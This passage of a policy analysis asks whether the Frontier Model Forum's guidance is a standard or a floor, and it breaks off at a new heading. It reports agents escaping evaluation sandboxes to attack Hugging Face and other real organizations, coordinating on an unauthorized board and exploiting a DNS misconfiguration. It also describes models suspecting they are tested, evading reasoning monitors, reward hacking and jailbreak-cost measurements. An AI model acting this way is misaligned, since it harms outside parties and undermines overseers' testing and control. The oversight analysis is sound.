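| Separate testing team | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Test version that refuses less | Yes for an older model, Opus 5.5. Unchecked for Mythos 5.2 | Yes, including a version with no biological safeguards |
| Human baseline | Partly. Experts estimated how long the work would take without the model | Unchecked |
| Outside experts | Three outside groups. Number of testers unchecked | At least two outside groups, one with published dates and versions. Number of testers unchecked |
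| Methods and limits | Publishes several weaknesses. The biology result that would cross the next threshold is apparently not disclosed | Publishes several weaknesses, including worse resistance to jailbreaks |
| Containment | Failed in tests of earlier models | Failed in July and September 2026, then rebuilt |

"Not disclosed" means the firm's report leaves the point out. "Not done" would mean there is evidence the firm skipped the practice, which isn't true of any entry. "Unchecked" means the firm might be following the practice, skipping it or not disclosing it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft aren't in the table because their newest reports are unchecked on all six points, which isn't evidence against them. Amazon published an outside test of Nova Premier, but that was in 2025.

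### What the newest releases show

OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside assessor, more access than the Forum had suggested. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received several versions of the same underlying model. One had its biological classifiers switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full safeguards of the public product.

Testing several versions exposed a fault that tests of the finished product alone would have missed. An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help evading screening (probably the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders). The versions with full safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request even with the classifiers off.

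SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Those 18 days are about as long as the Forum expects a firm's own bottleneck assessment to take. But SecureBio didn't receive the configurations OpenAI planned to launch until November 6, so it had them for only a week before its final report.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested OpenAI's models without the cyber safeguards in the public versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and in about 15 hours. AISI stressed that the models may be capable of more than its results show.

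Anthropic disables safeguards for at least some of its own tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a benchmark of 1,829 software flaws already published by researchers. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. This is a relative capability assessment in the Forum's sense. It has the weakness the Forum warned about, because descriptions of published flaws may be in a model's training data.

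Anthropic's human baseline is weaker than the Forum advises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in the virus scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

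These are opinions about how working with the model compares with working without it, and the exercise had no control group to measure the difference. In the novice laboratory trial, similar opinions didn't match the measured results. Anthropic may have run other tests with proper control groups, but the jump from 8.4 to 15 days in this exercise shouldn't count for much.

Anthropic was fairly open about what the exercise didn't show. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated how new its ideas were. thezvi thinks Anthropic was right to conclude that the model hadn't reached its next biology threshold, but complains that readers can't tell what result would have reached it. The member firms' cyber thresholds are also unclear about what result would reach them.

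Anthropic's outside testers were AISI, METR and Frontier Design. METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, which made METR less likely to underestimate the released model. METR also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

That estimate was for a different, internal model. But thezvi considers the two models close enough that Anthropic couldn't confidently say Mythos 5.2 stayed below one of its thresholds for autonomy. He may be wrong. The disagreement is visible only because METR published its own figure, which the Forum's guidance on outside assessments would not have required.

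According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened during development and that it had adjusted what the models refuse. It said GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting. This is a good limit to state, and the Forum's own 2023 case studies didn't include it.

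Nobody outside a firm can easily see whether its testers are separate from its developers. The Forum says most firms keep them apart, but it doesn't name them. Even if a system card clearly said they were separate, readers would have to take the firm's word for it unless an outside assessor had interviewed the staff.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the agents were looking for answers to their task. METR, which investigated the attack, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

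METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had a second failure on September 20. A model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a policy statement OpenAI published in November.

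Anthropic's tests had gone wrong too. In July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

In all these cases, the firm relied on a boundary with a hole in it. Such holes are especially bad in cyber evaluations, because the firm has asked a model that is good at hacking to solve a hacking problem. If the easiest solution goes through the hole, a persistent agent may well take it, even if it has no wish to escape.

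The Chinese report is based on OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it couldn't rely on a sandbox (a closed computing environment for running software safely) alone to hold a highly capable model. It has since disconnected the environments where it trains frontier models from the live internet and put several barriers around them, so that a model that gets through one still faces the others.

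OpenAI also built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is in the computers that run the models, so teams running individual experiments don't have to build their own and can't leave it out by mistake.

### Testing whether models stay inside

Both firms now measure how often their models break out when they have the chance. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

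| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement from 39% to 3.1% is large, but 3.1% of 1,800 is still about 56 scenarios. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models behaving better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.

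OpenAI's version, modeled on the Hugging Face attack, uses a honeypot, a decoy that the model has no permission to attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber, a new model for security work, left the decoy alone in 99.93% of tests, and in all tests when given the safety instructions OpenAI uses for customers. The Insider puts the previous version's failure rate at about 5%.

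A failure rate of 0.07% is very low for one agent. But if 1,200 agents, the number in the July evaluation, each had one such opportunity and acted independently, the chance that at least one attacked would be about 57% (1 − 0.9993^1200). Real agents aren't independent, as the message board showed, and each may have many opportunities. So a firm still needs a boundary that holds when a model misbehaves.

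OpenAI has also tested the barriers meant to contain models. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined software flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. This seems to me the most useful of the new tests because it checks the barrier instead of the model's behavior.

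### What the Forum had said about containment

The Forum had given little attention to containing a model during a test. In its 2025 report on capability assessments, it said that a model able to act on its own could cause trouble inside a company before release, but gave this as a reason to test early. As of September 2026, no title on the Forum's list of publications mentions containing models under evaluation.

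In March 2026, the Forum responded to a US government request for comments on the security of AI agents. It wrote in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that best-practice guidance was essential for building trust in agents. Its own brief followed on June 3, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is about agents at work for users. It concentrates on three ways an attacker could turn such an agent against its user:

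- prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email;
- memory poisoning, where the attacker gradually corrupts what the agent remembers between tasks;
- a compromised tool, which can run malicious code and also feed the agent false instructions.

The Forum acknowledges that an agent can also do harm without an attacker, by pursuing a harmless request in a way the user didn't intend. It says the same defenses may help, but doesn't discuss the problem further. The July attack was closer to this kind of problem.

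The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers, the outside services an agent uses, and users. It makes deployers, the companies that offer an agent to users, responsible for sandboxing, minimal access rights and monitoring for odd behavior. A developer testing its own agent is in effect also the deployer and the user, so a careful reader could apply this advice to evaluations. But the Forum never says so, and a team running a test might reasonably think the advice doesn't apply to it.

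Some of the Forum's advice would have been relevant to the September failure. The Forum recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, including rules on which networks it can reach, because the agent can't override them. The failure was a mistake in this kind of limit. The Forum warns that the protection some controls offer depends on how well people implement them, though this warning is about a protocol for connecting agents to tools.

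Other advice is poorly suited to containing agents in hacking tests. The Forum discusses the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, and one proposed rule is that no agent should have all three. An agent in a hacking test could satisfy the rule by having no private data and still attack a stranger's server through its external connection. The rule protects the user's secrets from an attacker but doesn't protect other people from the agent, as containment does.

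The Forum also recognized that people can't review every output when many agents work in parallel and influence one another. It suggested that human oversight might shift to monitoring whole workflows and stepping in only for risky actions, but left the question open. The 70,000 messages on the July board show that this soon became a practical problem.

### Attacking the safeguards from outside

Outsiders can check a firm's safeguards without its cooperation by attacking the public product. FAR.AI did this for four models in July 2026 and explains its method in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

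FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks and wrote software that recombined them. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models, covering weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

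| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI, not a Forum member | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |

The cost of a successful attack depends roughly on the price of each try and how many tries it takes. If a try cost $3 and one in a hundred worked, an attacker would expect to spend about $300. FAR.AI found nothing that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so its $14,000 figure is a lower limit that depends partly on how much testing it did.

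Even so, Google's model was at least 45 times cheaper to break than the models of two other founding members. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. If so, Google could have strengthened its safeguards with existing methods. Some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

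Google might reply that safeguards should match a model's abilities, as they do in the member firms' frameworks. In the terms of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, FAR.AI mainly measured how easy a jailbreak is to find, not how much an attacker gains from it. But FAR.AI describes all four as leading models with dangerous knowledge, so Google would need evidence about what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do to support this defense.

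The good results have limits too. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and says that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also held some attacks back.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than FAR.AI's. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The two results are compatible. OpenAI's figure appears to measure the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the public product, where classifiers can also block a request. OpenAI's test set may also contain jailbreaks that FAR.AI's software couldn't produce, and a jailbreak can work on some requests but fewer than three quarters of them.

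OpenAI also used much more computing in its own automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. No outside group with a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars could match that much computing. The automated search fits the Forum's advice on automating safeguard evaluations.

FAR.AI also has a grant from the Forum's AI Safety Fund. The leaderboard covers much the same subject as the grant, but FAR.AI doesn't credit the fund in its announcement, so the grant may have paid for other work. FAR.AI probably wasn't trying to please the fund's corporate donors, since it published the result for Gemini.

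### Gray Swan's later results

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming contests, scores newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. As of December 2026, the score for chemical and biological misuse is the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the score for reward hacking is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Reward hacking |
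|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Google's model again does worse than OpenAI's, but the gap has narrowed considerably since July, to about fourfold for chemical weapons and twofold for biological ones. Part of the change could be real progress by Google, since Gemini 4 Neon is a newer model. Part of it comes from the measure, because a single successful attempt is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

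Small differences in success rate per attempt grow over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts on chemical weapons would have about a 69% chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon, and about 25% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither figure is reassuring, although one successful answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

Gray Swan publishes every result but keeps its questions private, so outsiders can't check them. Its list of changes for December 2 mentions a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, so Meta, a member firm, may have contributed to that test.

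The FAR.AI results also go out of date quickly. Since July, Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 with newer versions, and Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That would benefit users whose harmless requests were being blocked, but FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 can't confirm Anthropic's claim.

### Which came first, the practice or the document

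A firm may follow a practice that the Forum recommends without having learned it from the Forum, because the documents often describe what members already do. The Forum says its July 2024 brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, drew on information its member firms had published and on discussions with their security experts.

At least 11 of the 30 notes in the June 2026 brief on agents cite a member firm's own publications. Anthropic introduced the open protocol for connecting agents to tools in November 2024, Meta published the rule against combining all three parts of the trifecta in October 2025, and OpenAI described its protection against malicious links in January 2026. All three came before the brief, so finding the firms doing these things today would be no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum had influenced them.

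The Forum could still have influenced the other member firms. For example, Microsoft might have adopted Meta's rule because its staff discussed the rule at a Forum meeting. Showing this would require finding a practice that most members lacked before the Forum published it and that several adopted soon afterward. Interviews with the people who made the change would help rule out other explanations, such as firms copying one another directly or responding to the same law.

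The failures also don't show that a firm ignored the guidance. Google could have read everything the Forum wrote about safeguards and judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't need more of them.

In the two clearest changes of 2026, OpenAI went beyond the Forum's documents rather than catching up with them. It gave SecureBio a model without biological safeguards when the Forum had said only that reduced safety training might help. It also rebuilt its research environments because its agents had attacked a real company. If the Forum now writes a brief on containing models under test, it will probably describe what OpenAI did.

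## Whether the guidance is a standard or a floor

If the Forum published what OpenAI learned about containing its agents, other firms could copy it but would not have to. Whether a Forum document is binding depends on its type.

### Four terms

One testing practice, making a low-refusal version of a model before its release, can illustrate all four terms.

A description of practice reports what firms do. For example, "four of the six firms test a low-refusal version" (an invented figure) is a factual claim, and it doesn't imply that the other two firms have done anything wrong.

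A best practice adds a judgment that one way of working is better than the alternatives, as in "Firms should test a low-refusal version, because the results are more accurate." A firm that ignores a best practice may be unwise, but it hasn't broken a rule.

A floor is a minimum that every firm in a group is supposed to meet, whoever sets it. "No member releases a frontier model without testing a low-refusal version" would be a floor if the members held one another to it, even without writing it down.

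*Guide 2* (2004), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, defines a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, aimed at achieving the best degree of order in a given context. Consensus means that no important interested group still opposes the document on a substantial issue, and that the people in charge have tried to take everyone's views into account. It doesn't have to be unanimous.

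This definition is broad enough to include guidelines. ISO 31000, on risk management, is a standard that contains only advice, and ISO doesn't intend it for certification. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems, contains requirements, and auditors can certify that a company meets them. An outsider can find that a company has failed to meet a standard only if the standard contains requirements.

A standard doesn't necessarily set a floor, because firms may ignore it, and a few competitors can agree on a floor in private without making it a standard.

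### Five tests

These definitions suggest five things to look for in the Forum's documents.

| Test | Does a floor need it? | Does a standard with requirements need it? | Do the Forum's documents have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding wording | Yes, or an equally clear shared expectation | Yes | No |
| An open process | No | Yes | Only in part |
| Checkable requirements | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Consequences for failing | Yes, even if only pressure from other firms | No, because buyers, regulators or courts can supply them | None that the Forum has published |
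| Regular revision | Yes, if the technology changes quickly | Yes. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years | New documents, but no revised editions by September 2026 |

### The wording

In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The Frontier Model Forum's 27-page report on capability assessments, published in 2025, uses "may" 84 times, "should" six times and "must" once, and it never uses "shall".

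About 30 of the 84 cases describe what developers may do. Most of the rest express uncertainty, for example that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. Five of the seven sections open with a summary that ends with a statement that developers "may adapt" the approaches to their own circumstances.

The six uses of "should" don't ask for much either:

- assessments should aim to connect what testers observe to specific threats and explain the reasoning;
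- testing schedules should leave some room for surprises;
- readers should treat projections of future abilities with caution;
- readers should also be cautious about negative results;
- future work should produce better ways of deciding when a capability is worrying;
- developers "may specify" when reassessment should occur.

None of these includes a specific test that a firm should run. The only "must" is that assessment methods in general must evolve as models do.

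Counting words is a crude method, because the Forum also recommends things by calling them "common good practices", as it does with low-refusal models. But the Forum adds that any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid". So a firm could use none of the three types of assessment and still claim to be consistent with the report, as long as it considered its own method rigorous.

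The Forum has a good scientific reason to permit alternative methods, because the current ones are new and a better one may come along. Standards often permit alternatives too, but they usually specify how a user can show that an alternative is as good. The Forum doesn't say who judges whether a method is rigorous.

The Forum admits on the last page that it doesn't give detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to require more safeguards. A floor for capability assessments would need to answer that question more than any other.

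The other technical reports are similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers controls that members are using or researching. Some of these controls may not be in use at any member, so the list as a whole may not even describe current practice.

### Process, checks and revision

The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, requires a balance of interests among the people who vote on a standard. For safety standards, no interest group may make up more than a third of the voters. Member firms hold all the seats on the Forum's operating board and have the final say over what the Forum publishes.

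Outsiders have some influence. Biosafety experts took part in the biology meetings, and the jailbreak rating framework is open for public comment. The Forum also wrote in its 2025 report on risk thresholds that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input", but it hasn't said how it would organize that.

Few of the Forum's recommendations can be checked. No single firm can violate the statement that "most frontier model developers maintain assessment teams that are separate from model development teams." A checkable version might require that the head of assessment not report to the head of model development, and that the firm publish an organization chart showing this.

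The tiers for reporting biological evaluations are the closest the guidance comes to a checkable list. An outsider could check whether a firm's public report includes items such as the research question, the testers' backgrounds and the limitations. The document that sets out these tiers would probably be the easiest of the Forum's documents to turn into a floor, though the Forum would have to remove some of the exceptions that let firms move items to a more restricted tier.

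Outsiders who grade the companies use their own criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies letter grades in six domains. They might have wanted independent criteria anyway, but they couldn't have failed a company using the Forum's guidance.

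The Frontier Model Forum publishes on new subjects as they come up, and it released six issue briefs in the first seven months of 2026. But its list of publications in September 2026 included no second editions, and the 2023 brief on red teaming still had its wrong figure.

### What the law does with industry practice

A document without binding wording can gain legal force if a law refers to it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

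The Forum's documents are an obvious candidate for the last category, since the largest developers wrote them together. But the law requires a firm only to describe its approach. A firm could probably comply by writing that it reviews the Forum's reports and adopts what it finds useful.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation if a firm breaks its own framework. If a firm copied a Forum recommendation into its framework as a promise, the state could enforce that promise, but only against that firm. Stelling and colleagues note that legislation increasingly builds companies' own frameworks into reporting requirements.

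Federal law could work in a similar way. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to internal controls, a team to implement them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that breaks such a public promise. None of the firms that praised the Forum's jailbreak scale promised to use it, so the FTC would have no promise to enforce.

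The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which firms can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits its signatories to evaluations that are at least "state of the art". A company accused of falling short might cite the Forum's reports as evidence of the state of the art at the time. Regulators could also cite them against a company that did less than the reports describe.

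US courts have long treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court still held the owner responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer that followed all of the Forum's guidance could still lose a lawsuit if it failed to take a cheap and effective precaution that the guidance omitted.

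### The argument that it is becoming a standard

The optimistic view of the Forum's guidance has four premises:

1. Standards often begin as informal documents that practitioners write for themselves.
2. The Forum's documents supply terms and methods that others in the field use.
3. Lawmakers and official standards bodies are drawing on industry practice.
4. The Forum has begun to open its process to the public.

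Formal standards can have informal beginnings. One example is CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. A US government advisory council developed it with a small group of experts, an association of security teams took it over, and the International Telecommunication Union later adopted it as a recommendation. People remember the informal documents that became standards and forget the ones that didn't, but the Frontier Model Forum is at least trying to contribute to standards. When it introduced its technical reports in 2025, it said that it wanted to "support efforts to develop standards" for putting frameworks into practice, because there was still significant variation between firms. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page includes standardized evaluation protocols among the workstream's aims.

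NTI's working group is building on the Forum's taxonomy, which is evidence of uptake, but the meaning of "red teaming", the Forum's oldest term, is still unsettled. *Red-teaming*, a practitioner's post in the newsletter Safety in Gray Areas, defines it as an "unstructured approach" to finding vulnerabilities, the opposite of the Forum's "structured process". The post praises the Forum's work but says that standards for red teaming "have yet to be defined", so two exercises on one model can differ completely in scope, access and length. The Forum could fairly reply that three years is a short time for a new field to agree on its vocabulary, but that also means the premise of shared terms is mostly a forecast.

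The Forum was a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and in September 2025 it commented on the outline of a draft NIST standard for testing and evaluating AI. This may not show much official influence, since anyone can send NIST a comment and SB 53 doesn't mention the Forum. But few other bodies could claim to represent a consensus of the largest developers. If so, the Forum will probably have a large influence on official standards, though NIST will write the standard.

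According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum is taking comments on its jailbreak scale, which it intends to be a common standard across companies. This is a start toward an open process, but the scale is only one of more than twenty documents, and the Forum will review the comments with its members. The process would be much more convincing if the Forum published the comments and explained why it rejected any of them.

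The argument shows that some of the Forum's material may end up in a standard, but it is weaker evidence that the Forum's own documents are becoming one. Three of the Forum's members apparently want a different organization to produce the standard.

OpenAI said on September 15, 2026, that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027 without government oversight.

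SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and it operates under a federal regulator, so SAFA would lack the most important part of that model unless it acquired similar powers.

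The plan also suggests that the Forum is not already setting standards for its members. If it were, SAFA's backers would have little reason to start again. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, notes that the Forum has similar aims but that the backers want an organization better able to carry out its decisions and take part in testing. The companies could still give SAFA the Forum's documents as a first draft.

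### The argument that it is a floor set by those who must meet it

A more skeptical view has three premises:

1. All six members have accepted some common minimum.
2. They chose that minimum themselves.
3. Firms that choose their own minimum will set it low.

The Forum's membership conditions, not its guidance, support the claim that there is a common minimum. A member has to disclose its guidelines for evaluating risk and show that it has safety reviews capable of delaying a release. These conditions may only require a firm to have a policy, however weak, but they still exclude a developer with none, so they are a floor, though a very low one.

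Members chose the minimum themselves, but outsiders supplied many of the ideas. Sixteen companies promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit that they would publish frameworks, and the Forum's 2025 report on capability assessments draws on work by METR, RAND and the British and American governments. Members decided which of these ideas to include and whether to write "may" or "must".

The main question is whether the Forum's members will set the minimum low. The usual argument that they will is that every firm has to agree, so the group can't demand more than its least willing member will accept. But strong firms sometimes want strict rules, because weaker rivals find them more expensive to follow. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had this in mind when he warned that companies asking for both new regulations and antitrust exemptions could look like they were "moat digging", according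 to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

A group of incumbents might set a floor too high for newcomers to meet, rather than one too low to protect the public. This is a serious worry about SAFA, which might one day decide which models need outside testing, but less so about the Forum's guidance, which newcomers can ignore as easily as members can. For now, pressure from the least willing member seems to better explain why the guidance uses "may" so often.

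### The argument that it is not yet even a floor

1. A floor exists only if a firm and its peers can tell when the firm has fallen below it.
2. The Forum's guidance doesn't let them tell.
3. Nothing happens to a member that falls short.

When the cases are clear, people often follow minimums that nobody has defined. Most scientists agree, without consulting a rulebook, that inventing data is wrong. But it is unclear whether 20 hours of red teaming is too little for a new model, and firms under pressure to release will tend to resolve the doubt in their own favor.

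Some of the Forum's advice is arguably clear enough to serve as a standard. The best example is probably its advice to test a model very similar to the one the firm will release, and a firm that tested a much weaker model would have trouble defending itself. But the Forum presents this as a common good practice and notes that some developers are exploring ways around it.

The lack of consequences is harder to establish, because members might criticize one another privately. When FAR.AI found that Google's safeguards were far easier to break than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, the other members may have complained. Gemini's later improvement could be a response to such complaints or to the publication of the result. But private complaints would be a weak sanction without an agreed measure of who was failing.

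*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" that defines attacks a frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI deliberately set it low and calls it a floor. A model that fails it can be broken with publicly known techniques. It isn't a standard by the ISO definition, since one group wrote it and no recognized body approved it, but it has checkable content, which the Forum's guidance lacks.

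Of the three arguments, the last is the strongest for the guidance documents. The main exception is the membership conditions, which concern whether a firm has a policy, not how well it tests.

### The chemical industry and the nuclear operators

Two older American programs show what can happen when an industry sets its own rules.

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared much stricter regulation. In 1988 the US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. The program had six codes of practice, on subjects such as pollution prevention and process safety. For the first decade, members did not need anyone outside the company to verify that they followed the codes.

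Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from US chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 to compare each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

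King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to make effective without explicit sanctions. Poor performers could share the group's good reputation by being members, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

Later research complicates this. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that plants owned by members emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. In a separate study, however, they estimated that the program reduced accidents by more than two thirds, possibly because an explosion is expensive and embarrassing for a company, while neighbors may never notice slow pollution. The plants weren't randomly assigned to the program, so unmeasured differences between them could affect all these results.

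The nuclear industry went further in 1979, when US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the US belongs to it. INPO rates each plant about every two years, after a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends weeks there. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

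The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant. Rees also describes the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not improved enough. In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and the top executives left. INPO's criticism worked much better once a regulator had shown that it would act.

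| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Well over 100 | A few dozen at first | 6 |
| Written requirements | Six codes | Detailed performance objectives | None on how to test |
| Inspection by people from outside the firm | No | Yes | No |
| Consequences | Expulsion, which the association didn't use | Ratings, peer pressure, insurance costs | None published |
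| A regulator behind it | The Environmental Protection Agency, for emissions | The NRC, which can close a plant | Partial, through laws such as SB 53 |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, since most utilities had local monopolies | Strong |

The Forum's small size is its main advantage, because six firms can easily watch one another. Its members are also starting to see, as INPO's do, that one member's failure can affect them all. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, Australia announced a law that would cover every frontier AI company operating there, not just OpenAI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan, which includes a regulator and significant penalties. The other five members would be regulated because of a failure that wasn't theirs, which gives them a reason to care how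 OpenAI runs its tests.

In most other respects the Forum is closer to Responsible Care, and it has even fewer written requirements and sanctions. Its members also compete far more than the utilities did, so they have reasons to hide methods that INPO's members could share. The chemical industry's result therefore gives some reason to expect that membership alone won't improve a firm's testing, though it doesn't prove this, because a harmful release might be more like an explosion than like slow pollution.

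Some scientists want oversight closer to the nuclear model. In October 2026, about 400 of them called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough.

### Who stands outside

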